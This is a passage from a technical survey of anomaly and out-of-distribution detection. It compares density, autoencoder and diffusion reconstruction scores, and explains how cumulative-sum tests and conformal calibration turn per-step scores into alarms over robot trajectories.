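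More flexible densities can replace the Gaussians. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in 2020 that flows detect novel images better when they train on high-level features, and Elflein and colleagues later trained energy-based models on such features. Average precision on natural novel images rose by 54% on average. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 with contrastive divergence, it rose from 61% to 97% when the novel images were house numbers and from 51% to 78% when they came from CIFAR-100. Adding a classification loss to a model of pixels gave a much smaller and less consistent gain.

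However, a density over features can't detect anything the features leave out. A flow on pixels is invertible, so two different images always get different vectors. A classifier doesn't have to be invertible, so it can map an otter and a cat to the same features if its training classes don't require it to tell them apart, which is called feature collapse. Every score computed from those features is then the same for both animals, even if the density model is perfect. Le Lan and Dinh's argument still applies too, because a nonlinear rescaling of the features can change which feature vectors look rare.

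Elflein and colleagues report an extreme example of what the features can lose. They fed their CIFAR-10 models house-number images with pixel values from 0 to 255, a much larger range than in training. The flow trained on raw pixels detected these images perfectly. The energy-based model trained on features by contrastive divergence had an average precision of 30.69%, the value that results when the two sets are equally large and every novel image gets a higher density than every familiar one.

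## Reconstruction error and its relation to density

An autoencoder has to keep more detail than a classifier does, because it learns to rebuild the whole input. Its encoder compresses an input $x$ into a short list of numbers, called the code, and its decoder turns the code into a copy $r(x)$. Training adjusts both parts to lower the average reconstruction error on normal data, usually the squared distance

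$$\ell(x) = \|x - r(x)\|^2$$

The detector needs no labels and flags any input whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold set on held-out normal data. It relies on the code being able to represent only the patterns in the training data, so that novel inputs are reconstructed poorly. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) demonstrates this with an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits. A picture of a shoe mixed in with the digits had the highest error, 0.062.

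### What the error measures in the linear case

Suppose the data follow a two-dimensional Gaussian centred on (0, 0), with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 along the two axes, and the code holds a single number. If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best code is given by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Here PCA keeps the first coordinate, and the decoder replaces the second with its mean, zero. The point $(x_1, x_2)$ is therefore reconstructed as $(x_1, 0)$, with squared error $x_2^2$.

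The log density of a point is a constant minus half of $x_1^2/4 + x_2^2/0.01$. Two points show the difference:

| Point | $x_1^2/4 + x_2^2/0.01$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 25 | 0 |
| (0, 0.5) | 25 | 0.25 |

Both points are five standard deviations from the centre, so they are equally improbable. A threshold that accepts 95% of normal points would be about 0.04, and the detector would then flag the second point and accept the first.

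The error therefore reflects only the part of the log density that comes from the directions the code discards. If there are several such directions, it also weights them incorrectly because, unlike the Mahalanobis score, it adds up squared deviations without dividing each by its variance.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that a linear autoencoder has inputs with zero reconstruction error at any distance from the training data. One can find them by moving outward from the edge of the data along the directions that the code keeps. In the example, the autoencoder also returns (1000, 0) unchanged.

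### Denoising and the gradient of the log density

A denoising autoencoder receives training inputs with random noise added and learns to return the clean versions. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out what the best possible denoiser does. For Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$r(x) - x \approx \sigma^2\, \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x}$$

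The left side is the residual, the change the autoencoder makes to its input, and the right side is proportional to the gradient of the log density. Vincent had reached a similar result in 2011 for autoencoders of a particular form, showing that denoising is equivalent to score matching on a slightly blurred version of the data density.

Many clean inputs could have produced a given noisy one. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each is. If the data are denser on one side of the noisy input, the average lies toward that side.

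Points with equal density can have very different gradients. The gradient has length 10/4 = 2.5 at (10, 0) and 0.5/0.01 = 50 at (0, 0.5). A denoising autoencoder would change (10, 0), which PCA leaves unchanged, but its squared error there would be 400 times smaller than at (0, 0.5).

The gradient also doesn't determine how high the density is. Suppose normal data form two equal clusters on a line, centred at −4 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. At 0, the density is about 1,500 times lower than at the cluster centres, but the gradient is zero because the two clusters' contributions cancel. An ordinary point at 5 has a gradient of about −1, so its error is larger than that of a point at 0. The gradient is also zero at a peak of the density and throughout any flat region, whether the density there is high or almost zero.

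Alain and Bengio observed this in an autoencoder trained on points along a spiral. Halfway between two arms of the spiral, where there were no data, the residual changed direction and the error was low. They used this result to dispute a 2008 proposal by Ranzato and colleagues that reconstruction error is an energy. If the residual approximates a gradient, the error reflects how steeply the energy changes rather than the energy itself. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, also warns that a low reconstruction error doesn't imply a high estimated probability.

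The residuals contain information about density, since integrating them along a path between two points and dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives the approximate difference in log density. A detector that uses only the size of the residual at one point doesn't compute this difference. The estimate would also be unreliable far from the data, because training with little noise never includes inputs from there.

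### Novel inputs that come back intact

Autoencoders often rebuild novel inputs accurately. Yoon, Noh and Park call this outlier reconstruction in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021). Their autoencoder, trained on handwritten digits, also rebuilt plain black images, fragments of digits, and characters from other alphabets. It failed to rebuild a picture of a shirt, so it hadn't learned to copy every input.

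Yoon and colleagues also trained autoencoders on nine of the ten digits and tested them on the tenth. When the missing digit was 1, the AUROC was only 0.131, so the autoencoder usually reconstructed 1s with less error than the digits it was trained on. They suggest that parts of other digits can combine to form the missing one. For instance, a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9.

Simple images are even more easily mistaken for in-distribution data. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.032 on house numbers. When they trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.994. Reconstruction error thus fails in the same direction as the density models.

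Bouman and Heskes searched for failures directly. They trained a convolutional autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7 with a code of two numbers, decoded a grid of possible codes, and measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt each image. One image that resembled none of the three digits had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. When they used the digits 0 and 1, an image that mixed the two had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error on any training image was 1.61.

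The two failures have different causes. A ReLU network is linear far from the data, so it can extrapolate as PCA does. Sigmoid units level off, which limits extrapolation, but they can still leave a region of low error between two clusters. Whether an autoencoder failed obviously depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. Some regions of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. An engineer with only normal data therefore can't tell from a low training error whether the detector will work.

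### The size of the bottleneck

An autoencoder that copied every input would have zero error everywhere, so designers must restrict it. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) lists short codes, added noise and penalties on sensitivity to the input as ways to restrict it. A short code, called a bottleneck, has to be long enough to reconstruct normal inputs accurately but short enough that novel inputs come back distorted.

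The right bottleneck size depends on the novel inputs, which are unknown in advance. Graham and colleagues varied the bottleneck for several kinds of autoencoder and found no setting that worked for all pairs of datasets. One of these autoencoders, MemAE, builds its reconstructions from a memory of learned patterns. With a deeper network and a larger memory, its AUROC rose from 0.569 to 0.915 for telling clothing from digits, but fell from 0.986 to 0.893 for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10. Even a small bottleneck can fail, as in Bouman and Heskes' examples, where the codes held only two numbers.

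Another approach uses the code itself as evidence. Adding the Mahalanobis distance between codes to the reconstruction error raised Graham and colleagues' AUROC from 0.750 to 0.949 for clothing against digits, but only from 0.032 to 0.045 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. In *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, Yoshihashi, You and colleagues train one network to both classify and reconstruct its inputs. Their detector measures how far the class outputs and codes together lie from the average for each class, and does not use the reconstruction error. The network learns to reconstruct only so that the code keeps details a classifier would discard.

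### Training the error to be an energy

Yoon and colleagues accept that an ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error isn't an energy for the data, but they train an autoencoder whose error is. Their normalised autoencoder uses the error $\ell(x)$ as the energy in the Gibbs distribution, so $p(x)$ is proportional to $e^{-\ell(x)/T}$, and it learns by maximum likelihood, like the energy-based models in the previous section. Any novel input that it reconstructs well should eventually appear among the model's own samples, and training will then increase that input's reconstruction error.

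In the linear example, an ordinary linear autoencoder has zero error along the whole first axis, so the partition function $Z$ is infinite and the error doesn't define a density. A normalised autoencoder can match the Gaussian exactly. One that does so, with $T = 0.02$, shrinks the first coordinate by 5% and discards the second. It reconstructs the point (10, 0) as (9.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.25, the same as for (0, 0.5). Points of equal density now have equal error, but the autoencoder reconstructs normal data slightly less accurately.

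With images, the samples are hard to find. The original form of contrastive divergence starts from training images and takes only a few steps, so it may never reach a distant region where the error is low. Yoon and colleagues instead start from a random code and adjust it in small noisy steps until the decoded image has a low error, then decode it and take further steps in pixel space. This is similar to the search that Bouman and Heskes used to find failures, but it runs throughout training.

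The table compares the AUROCs with those of a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder outputs a distribution over codes, and training penalises this distribution for differing from a fixed one, usually a standard Gaussian. The VAE therefore gives both a reconstruction error and a lower bound on the log density, and either can serve as the score.

| Familiar and novel images | Autoencoder | VAE, error | VAE, likelihood | Normalised autoencoder |
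|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine digits, held-out 1 | 0.131 | 0.391 | 0.326 | 0.919 |
| Nine digits, average over held-out digits | 0.677 | 0.839 | 0.813 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.175 | 0.191 | 0.185 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10, plain grey images | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, celebrity faces | 0.655 | 0.662 | 0.684 | 0.887 |

The VAE's penalty helped with digits but hardly helped with house numbers. The normalised autoencoder's gains depended on the sampling method. With ordinary contrastive divergence, its average on held-out digits was 0.679, almost the same as without normalisation. The normalised autoencoder's result on house numbers is close to the 0.91 that Du and colleagues reported for their energy-based model. This comparison is rough because the two papers report very different figures for the same older model, IGEBM (0.371 and 0.63).

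Normalisation doesn't remove the dependence on coordinates that Le Lan and Dinh described. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this dependence for an ordinary autoencoder and a flow. The normal data were two independent standard Gaussian variables, and the anomalies had the same distribution shifted by 1 in each variable. Both detectors worked reasonably well in the original coordinates, failed when each value was replaced by its cumulative probability, and did worse than chance after another nonlinear change. A classifier trained to separate normal data from a mixture containing 10% anomalies did equally well in all three cases, as expected, because it estimates a likelihood ratio, which doesn't depend on the coordinates.

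### Reconstruction with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a denoiser trained at many noise levels. Graham and colleagues add noise to an image, use the model to remove it, and compare the result with the original. Light noise preserves most of the image, much as a large bottleneck does. At full noise nothing of the original remains, so the model generates an unrelated image. The user can therefore vary the bottleneck after training by changing the noise level.

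They rebuilt each image from 100 noise levels and measured each rebuilt image's distance from the original by squared pixel error and by LPIPS, which compares the features that an image-recognition network computes from the two images. They standardised the 200 values for each image using familiar images, then averaged them. The table shows AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Novel images | Autoencoder | Diffusion, pixel error | Diffusion, LPIPS | Diffusion, both |
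|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.032 | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.753 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
| CIFAR-10 upside down | 0.501 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.632 |

On house numbers, pixel error remained worse than chance even with 100 noise levels. Most of the final improvement came from comparing images by another network's features, so the result isn't good evidence that a variable bottleneck solves the problem. Combining the distances helped on upside-down images, but the plain autoencoder did better on faces. The method was much more consistent on medical scans, where it separated one type of scan from the others with an AUROC of at least 0.993.

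The full procedure evaluates the network 5,050 times per image. Using 25 noise levels reduced this to 1,225 evaluations and lowered the average AUROC by only 0.006. With 13 levels, the method needed 637 evaluations and the average fell by 0.015. Graham and colleagues considered the method suitable for medical imaging, where a result within minutes may be acceptable, but less suitable for self-driving cars.

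Later work reduces the computation by removing the noise in one step. *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (2024) averages the one-step error over several noisy copies of a satellite image. It uses light noise, on the grounds that satellite images share their overall structure and differ mainly in detail. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) applies a one-step error to states and actions in reinforcement learning from recorded data, and recommends random noise levels over a fixed one. It describes the error as a direct measure of how well an input conforms to the data, but the theory doesn't support this in general.

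Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *EigenScore* that denoising error is larger on average on novel inputs. Their proof shows that a denoiser trained on familiar data can't do better on novel images than one trained on the novel data. Detection depends on a different comparison, between the first denoiser's errors on novel images and its errors on familiar ones.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, analyse that second comparison and show that the order can reverse even with a perfect denoiser. The difference in average error has two parts:

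$$\text{novel error} - \text{familiar error} = (\text{novel difficulty} - \text{familiar difficulty}) + \text{mismatch}$$

The difficulty of a kind of data is the error that remains after the best denoiser for that data removes the noise. Mismatch is the extra error from using the best denoiser for familiar data on novel data. Mismatch can't be negative, but novel data can still have a lower total error than familiar data if its difficulty is lower by more than the mismatch.

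Suppose familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, novel data have the same mean but a variance of 0.25, and the noise has variance 1. The best denoiser for familiar data halves each noisy value. Its average squared error is 0.5 on familiar data and 0.3125 on novel data, so the novel inputs look more familiar. A denoiser fitted to the novel data would have an error of 0.2. Using the wrong denoiser therefore adds only 0.1125 to the error on novel data, which is less than the 0.3 by which those data are easier to denoise. Images of house numbers are a similar case, since they vary less than CIFAR-10 images around roughly the same average.

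EigenScore instead measures the spread of the clean images that could have produced a noisy one. It estimates this spread from how the denoiser's output responds to small changes in the noisy image, and adds it up over the directions where it's largest. Shoushtari and colleagues report an AUROC up to 5% higher than the best competing method's. However, the spread doesn't have to be larger for novel inputs either. In the Gaussian example, the familiar denoiser gives a spread of 0.5 for every input.

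DUO combines the reconstruction error with the sensitivity of one of the denoiser's inner layers. To choose the layer, Javid and colleagues test which one best distinguishes familiar images from rotated or flipped copies. This needs no novel examples, but it assumes that a layer sensitive to rotation will also respond to other kinds of novelty. They report that DUO's average AUROC is about 6 points higher than the strongest competitor's, and that it runs more than 30 times as fast as EigenScore. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes another group of recent detectors, which use the process of adding noise instead of reconstructing the image.

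Energy, density and reconstruction error differ in what they estimate, what they need in training, and which novel inputs they tend to accept:

| Score | What it estimates | What training needs | Novel inputs that often pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of a classifier's logits | How strongly an input activates features of the known classes | Class labels, plus outliers if fine-tuned | Inputs that share features with a known class, and some extreme inputs far from the data |
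| Log density | Probability per unit of volume, in the chosen coordinates | Normal data without labels | Smooth or simple images, especially under flows and autoregressive models |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | Distance from an input to its rebuilt copy | Normal data without labels, and a suitable bottleneck | Simple images, new combinations of familiar parts, and extensions of familiar variation |
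| Denoising or diffusion reconstruction error | Steepness of the log density for light noise, and difficulty of denoising more generally | Normal data with noise added | Inputs that are easy to denoise, and points midway between clusters |

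## Turning step-by-step scores into an alarm over a trajectory

Energy, density and reconstruction scores each rate one input at a time, but a controller has to decide whether a whole run should continue or stop and switch to a fallback. Inputs in a closed loop depend on earlier actions, so small errors can compound. Scores also rise and fall during normal runs as the task moves from one stage to the next.

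### How small errors lead to unfamiliar states

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert, such as a person steering a robot by remote control. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, trains only on the expert's runs and treats each recorded pair of observation and action as a separate example. When the policy acts by itself, one mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it is more likely to make another.

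In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved a bound on how far such errors can compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy $\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert $\pi^*$ in the states that the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The expected total costs $J$ over $T$ steps then satisfy

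$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Suppose a policy makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 and a run lasts 500 steps. If the policy always stayed on the expert's path, it would average half a mistake per run. The bound on extra cost is $500^2 \times 0.001 = 250$, half the largest possible cost. For runs of 250 steps, the bound is 62.5.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal reason for the square. Suppose the policy never recovers from its first mistake, so it loses that step and every later one. The first mistake happens at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and loses $T - t + 1$ steps. With the same numbers, the average loss over all runs is about 107 steps. About 39% of runs contain a mistake, and those runs lose about 271 steps on average.

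The cost grows more slowly if the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes. If recovering from any single mistake adds at most $u$ to the cost, the bound on the extra cost becomes $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the states that the policy itself visits. With $u = 5$, the extra cost is at most 2.5. To lower that error rate, Ross and colleagues let the partly trained policy run, ask the expert for the right action in each state it reaches, and retrain on all the data so far. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain behavior cloning can also avoid growth with $T^2$. The result requires training with the logarithmic loss, an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, and a policy that uses the same parameters at every step and is flexible enough to represent the expert.

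With continuous actions, errors can grow much faster. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where the loss grows in proportion to $2^T\epsilon$. Many robot policies use action chunking, predicting several actions from one observation and executing them before observing again. If the predictions remain accurate throughout the chunk, executing $k$ actions at a time reduces the growth factor to at most the order of $(k+1)^{T/k}$. For $T = 20$ and $k = 10$, the two factors are about a million and 121. A policy that chooses each action from an observation $k$ steps old has the same bound, because older observations contain less accumulated error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that if the controlled system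 is itself stable, long enough chunks keep the error bounded for runs of any length.

Compounding errors eventually make a failing run easier to detect, because the inputs become less and less familiar, but by then it may be too late to recover. They also make a policy's successful runs differ somewhat from the expert's demonstrations, so a threshold set on demonstrations could reject normal behavior. It is safer to set the threshold on the policy's own successful runs.

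### Normal scores depend on the phase of the task

Lazzati and colleagues give an example from a simulated task in which a robot opens the bottom drawer of a cabinet. The human demonstrator moves the gripper down to the handle, pauses for several steps, and then pulls. During the pause, near step 80, a policy that looks only at the current observation predicts the demonstrator's next action much less accurately. The image hardly changes, so the policy can't tell whether to wait or pull. A policy that uses an older observation doesn't have this jump in error.

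An alarm based on this error could go off at step 80, even though the run is a normal, successful demonstration. A fixed threshold high enough to prevent this false alarm would miss smaller anomalies in the easy parts of the task. Other scores can have the same problem. For example, a reconstruction error may rise whenever the gripper covers part of the object, because the image is harder to reconstruct.

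The policy also tends to go wrong at the pause. When Lazzati and colleagues ran the robot with the policy that uses only the current observation, the robot departed from the demonstrator's behavior at this point and reached unfamiliar states. High scores near step 80 can therefore come from a normal part of the task or from the start of a failure.

### False alarms over a run

Suppose a threshold rejects 5% of normal inputs and the scores at different steps are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm in 500 steps is

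$$1 - 0.95^{500} \approx 0.999999999993$$

If each step independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the first one comes at step 20 on average. To limit false alarms to 5% of 500-step runs, the rate per step would have to be $1 - 0.95^{1/500}$, or about 0.0001, which is one false alarm per 9,750 steps.

Scores in a real run are correlated, which usually makes a run less likely to contain a false alarm at a given rate per step. If the 500 scores came in 25 blocks of 20 identical values, there would be only 25 independent chances of an alarm. With a 5% rate per step, 72% of normal runs would raise a false alarm. Reducing this to 5% of runs would require a rate per step of about 0.2%, which is 20 times the rate needed for independent scores. In the extreme case where the score is constant throughout each run, a 5% rate per step would produce false alarms in 5% of runs.

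A false-alarm rate of 0.0001 per step keeps the probability of any false alarm in a 500-step run at or below 5%, however the steps are correlated, because that probability can't exceed the sum of the 500 per-step probabilities. But this rate may be much stricter than necessary, which would make the detector miss more anomalies. In practice, an engineer doesn't know how many independent chances for a false alarm a run contains, and setting the threshold on whole runs avoids having to estimate that number.

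### Accumulating weak evidence

An anomaly may raise the score only slightly at each step but continue for a long time. A sequential test can detect it by combining evidence across steps. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, the test updates the ratio of the data's likelihood under an alternative hypothesis to their likelihood under normal conditions. It accepts the alternative if the ratio rises above an upper boundary, accepts normal conditions if it falls below a lower one, and otherwise collects more data.

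Suppose the anomaly scores $x_t$ are independent and Gaussian with variance 1, and higher values mean less familiar. Their mean is 0 in normal conditions and $\delta$ after a change. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for one score is then

$$\delta x_t - \frac{\delta^2}{2} = \delta\left(x_t - \frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

A score above $\delta/2$ is evidence for a change, and a score below it is evidence against. Wald's test compares two hypotheses about all the data, whereas a monitor has to detect a change that may begin at any step. Page's cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, handles this by never letting the sum fall below zero:

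$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

It raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The constant $k$, called the slack, makes the sum tend to fall in normal conditions. With $k = 0.25$, the scores 0.1, 0.9, 1.2 and −0.4 give sums of 0, 0.65, 1.60 and 0.95. The reset at zero prevents a long normal period from building up a large negative total that a later anomaly would first have to cancel.

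*Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides, recommends $k = \delta/2$, the same value as in the likelihood ratio. Among cumulative-sum tests with the same false alarm rate, the test with this $k$ detects a shift of size $\delta$ soonest. Engineers compare such tests by average run length, which the software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long in normal conditions and short after a change, when it measures the detection delay, the number of steps between the start of an anomaly and the first alarm.

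Siegmund's approximation gives the average run length for Gaussian scores:

$$\text{average run length} \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166$$

Here $\Delta$ is the mean score minus the slack, and the sum starts at zero. For a shift of 0.5, the slack is 0.25, so $\Delta$ is −0.25 before the change and 0.25 after it. A threshold of 13.06 gives one false alarm per 9,750 steps and an average delay of about 49 steps after the change. A simple estimate gives a similar delay, since a sum that rises by an average of 0.25 per step needs about 52 steps to reach 13.

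A single-step threshold with the same false-alarm rate would be 3.71. After a shift of 0.5, each score exceeds it with probability 0.00066, so the alarm takes about 1,500 steps on average. Most 500-step runs would end before the alarm.

| Shift in the mean score | Average delay, single-step threshold of 3.71 | Average delay, cumulative sum with slack 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1,500 steps | 49 steps |
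| 1 | 300 steps | 18 steps |
| 2 | 23 steps | 8 steps |
| 4 | 1.6 steps | 4 steps |

The cumulative sum detects small shifts much faster but very large ones more slowly. A robot that has to react immediately to a severe fault could use both tests and divide the permitted false alarms between them.

These figures assume that the normal mean is constant and known. If the normal score is 1 higher than usual during a 20-step pause at a drawer handle, the sum gains about $20 \times 0.75 = 15$, enough to raise an alarm in a normal run. If the true normal mean is always 0.25 above the estimate, the slack no longer pulls the sum down, and false alarms occur about every 200 steps instead of every 9,750. Subtracting the normal mean for the current phase of the task helps with the pause, but it requires identifying which phase the robot is in.

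Correlation also affects a cumulative sum differently from a single-step threshold. High scores tend to follow one another, so the sum reaches the threshold by chance more often. If the correlation between scores is 0.5 one step apart and halves with each further step, the variance of a long sum is three times as large as it would be if the scores were independent. A rough calculation then gives one false alarm every 100 to 200 steps.

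Adding up scores doesn't help if the score doesn't respond to the anomaly. Nasvytis and colleagues tested this with noise whose strength stayed the same while the relation between successive values changed. A detector that looked at one transition at a time could give every step a normal score, and adding up its scores often helped little. Their detector, DEXTER, computes a score from the last ten steps, using features such as how strongly successive values are correlated. DEXTER+C applies a cumulative sum to these scores. Aljaafari and colleagues use only two features per window: the mean, which responds to drift in the signal's level, and a measure of similarity between the latest value and earlier ones, which responds to changes in the signal's shape.

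### Calibrating on whole runs

Conformal calibration avoids the need to model correlation by reducing each run to one number. An engineer collects $n$ normal runs that weren't used to train the score and records the highest anomaly score in each:

$$M_i = \max_t\; s_{i,t}$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is the score at step $t$ of run $i$. To limit false alarms to a share $\alpha$ of normal runs, the engineer sorts the maxima from lowest to highest and uses the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. The detector raises an alarm when a score exceeds the threshold.

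With 50 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the position is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest maximum. If the new run is normal, its maximum is equally likely to have any rank among the 51 old and new maxima. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 2/51, or 3.9%. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 runs. With ten runs, even using the highest maximum as the threshold only guarantees a rate of at most 1/11, or about 9%.

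The guarantee requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. This holds if, for example, the same policy performs the same range of tasks from independently chosen starting positions. The steps within a run aren't exchangeable, because a robot has to reach a handle before it can pull it, but they don't need to be. Each run contributes only its maximum score, so the scores within it can be correlated in any way. Pooling all 25,000 steps from 50 runs of 500 steps would not give the same guarantee, because a threshold that 5% of the pooled steps exceed could be exceeded at least once in every run.

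The bound holds on average over the choice of calibration runs and the new run, so an unlucky set of calibration runs can give a threshold that is too low. With 50 independent runs and the threshold set at the second-highest maximum, there is about a 28% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5%, and about a 3% chance that it is above 10%.

Changing the policy or the task voids the guarantee, even if the score and the robot stay the same. A retrained policy may take another route past an object, which changes its inputs, or move more slowly, which gives the score more steps in which to cross the threshold. The false-alarm rate could rise or fall, and the old calibration runs can't show which, so the engineer needs new runs with the new policy or task. Repeatedly adjusting the score to improve its results on the calibration runs also undermines the guarantee, because the score has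 then been fitted to those runs but not to a new one.

The same method works for a cumulative sum if the engineer records its highest value in each run. DEXTER+C sets its threshold in nearly this way, with a target of one false alarm per 100 normal runs. In the published pseudocode, however, the sum can go below zero during calibration but resets to zero in use, so the same scores never give a lower sum in use and often give a higher one. If the code matches the pseudocode, the false-alarm rate would be about 2% instead of 1% for independent scores over long runs.

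*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) uses a running total with no slack or reset. The total can only rise, so its highest value in a run is the final one, and Agia sets the threshold from the final totals of successful runs. Agia proves that the probability of a false alarm at any point in a new run from the same distribution is at most the chosen rate.

When an alarm compares the running total of scores with a fixed threshold, the detection delay depends on when the anomaly begins. Suppose normal runs last 100 steps and add 1 per step, and the threshold is 110. If an anomaly doubles the score from step 10 onward, the total takes another 50 steps to reach the threshold. If the same anomaly begins at step 80, it takes only 15. A successful but unusually slow run can also exceed the threshold.

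These guarantees limit false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy all of them. Agia points out that a guarantee on detecting failures would require calibration data from failed runs as well as successful ones. Even then, it would apply only to failures like those in the data.

### Thresholds that change during the run

A single threshold for the whole run has to allow for the highest normal score at any stage. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) object that a fixed threshold ignores how scores normally change over time. They use one that varies with the step, $\mu_t + b_t$, where $\mu_t$ is the mean normal score at step $t$ and $b_t$ is an allowance above it.

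One way to build such a band uses two sets of normal runs. The first set provides the mean $\mu_t$ and the spread $w_t$ of the scores at each step. For each run in the second set, the engineer records the largest standardized deviation:

$$M_i = \max_t \frac{s_{i,t} - \mu_t}{w_t}$$

The conformal threshold on these maxima is a single number $c$, and the allowance is $b_t = c\,w_t$. A normal run crosses the band only if its largest deviation exceeds $c$, so the false-alarm guarantee still covers the whole run. Setting a separate threshold at the 95th percentile of each step's scores would also let the threshold vary, but a normal run would have hundreds of chances to cross it.

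Suppose the normal score has a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.2 for most of the drawer task, but a mean of 4 and a spread of 1 during the pause. With $c = 3$, the threshold is 1.6 for most of the run and 7 during the pause. A score of 3 at step 20, which is outside the pause, raises an alarm, whereas a fixed threshold of about 7 would miss it.

The band depends on normal runs having similar timing. If one run reaches the handle at step 80 and another at step 95, a band based on step numbers has to be wide between those steps. Basing the band on an estimate of the robot's progress through the task may help, but that estimate could fail in unfamiliar conditions. The band is also widest where normal scores vary most, which in the drawer task may be where the policy is most likely to go wrong.

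### Novelty, changed dynamics and coming failure

A score that detects unfamiliar observations does not necessarily predict failure. Agia tested three scores that compare a robot's observations with those from successful runs, in a simulated task where two robots close a box. With familiar boxes, the scores accepted 95% to 98% of successful runs. When the boxes had sizes outside the training range, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but all three scores flagged every successful run. The scores correctly detected that the boxes were new, but could not distinguish runs that would fail from those that would succeed. In another task, where the robot pushes an object into position, a score of this type predicted failure well because unfamiliar observations happened to coincide with failure.

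Failures can also begin in familiar conditions. Park and colleagues describe a robot that picks up a carrot correctly but fails to put it in a bowl. The kitchen, carrot and bowl could all be familiar, and the images may look unusual only after the carrot has missed the bowl.

A density over single states can miss a change in the environment's dynamics. Suppose a cart's wheels begin to slip, so that a push produces only half the usual gain in speed. Each position and speed may still be common in the training data. To detect the change, a score has to measure how plausible the next state is given the current state and action. A transition model, which predicts the next state from those two, can provide such a score. Changed dynamics don't necessarily lead to failure either, because the controller may still finish the task by pushing harder.

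| Situation | Unfamiliar observations | Changed dynamics | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wall color, and the policy copes | Yes | No | No |
| Slipping wheels, and the controller pushes harder | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| Familiar carrot and bowl, but the robot misses the bowl | Not at first | No | Yes |
| Smudged lens, and the robot hits a wall | Yes | No | Yes |

The target also determines when an alarm counts as late. For a smudge, the delay is counted from the moment it appears on the lens, even if the robot is still driving safely. For a failure, it is counted from the first step that leads to the failure, which is often hard to identify. Park and colleagues note that failed runs can contain many normal steps before anything goes wrong. If a test labels every step of a failed run as anomalous, it penalizes a detector for not raising an alarm while the robot is still picking up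 the carrot correctly.

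## Energy, density and prediction scores in reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement-learning agents use a network that outputs one number per action, much as a classifier outputs one logit per class. The energy formula accepts any list of numbers, so an engineer could apply it to these outputs and read low energy as a sign of a familiar state. However, the meaning of the energy depends on the agent, because some agents output estimates of future reward and others output logits that a softmax turns into action probabilities.

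### Energy on a value network

The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward an agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus, with weight $\alpha$, for choosing actions at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) derives the value of a whole state under this objective. With a finite number of actions, it is

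$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

The soft value is minus the energy, with action values in place of logits and $\alpha$ in place of the temperature. Low energy therefore means the agent expects a lot of reward.

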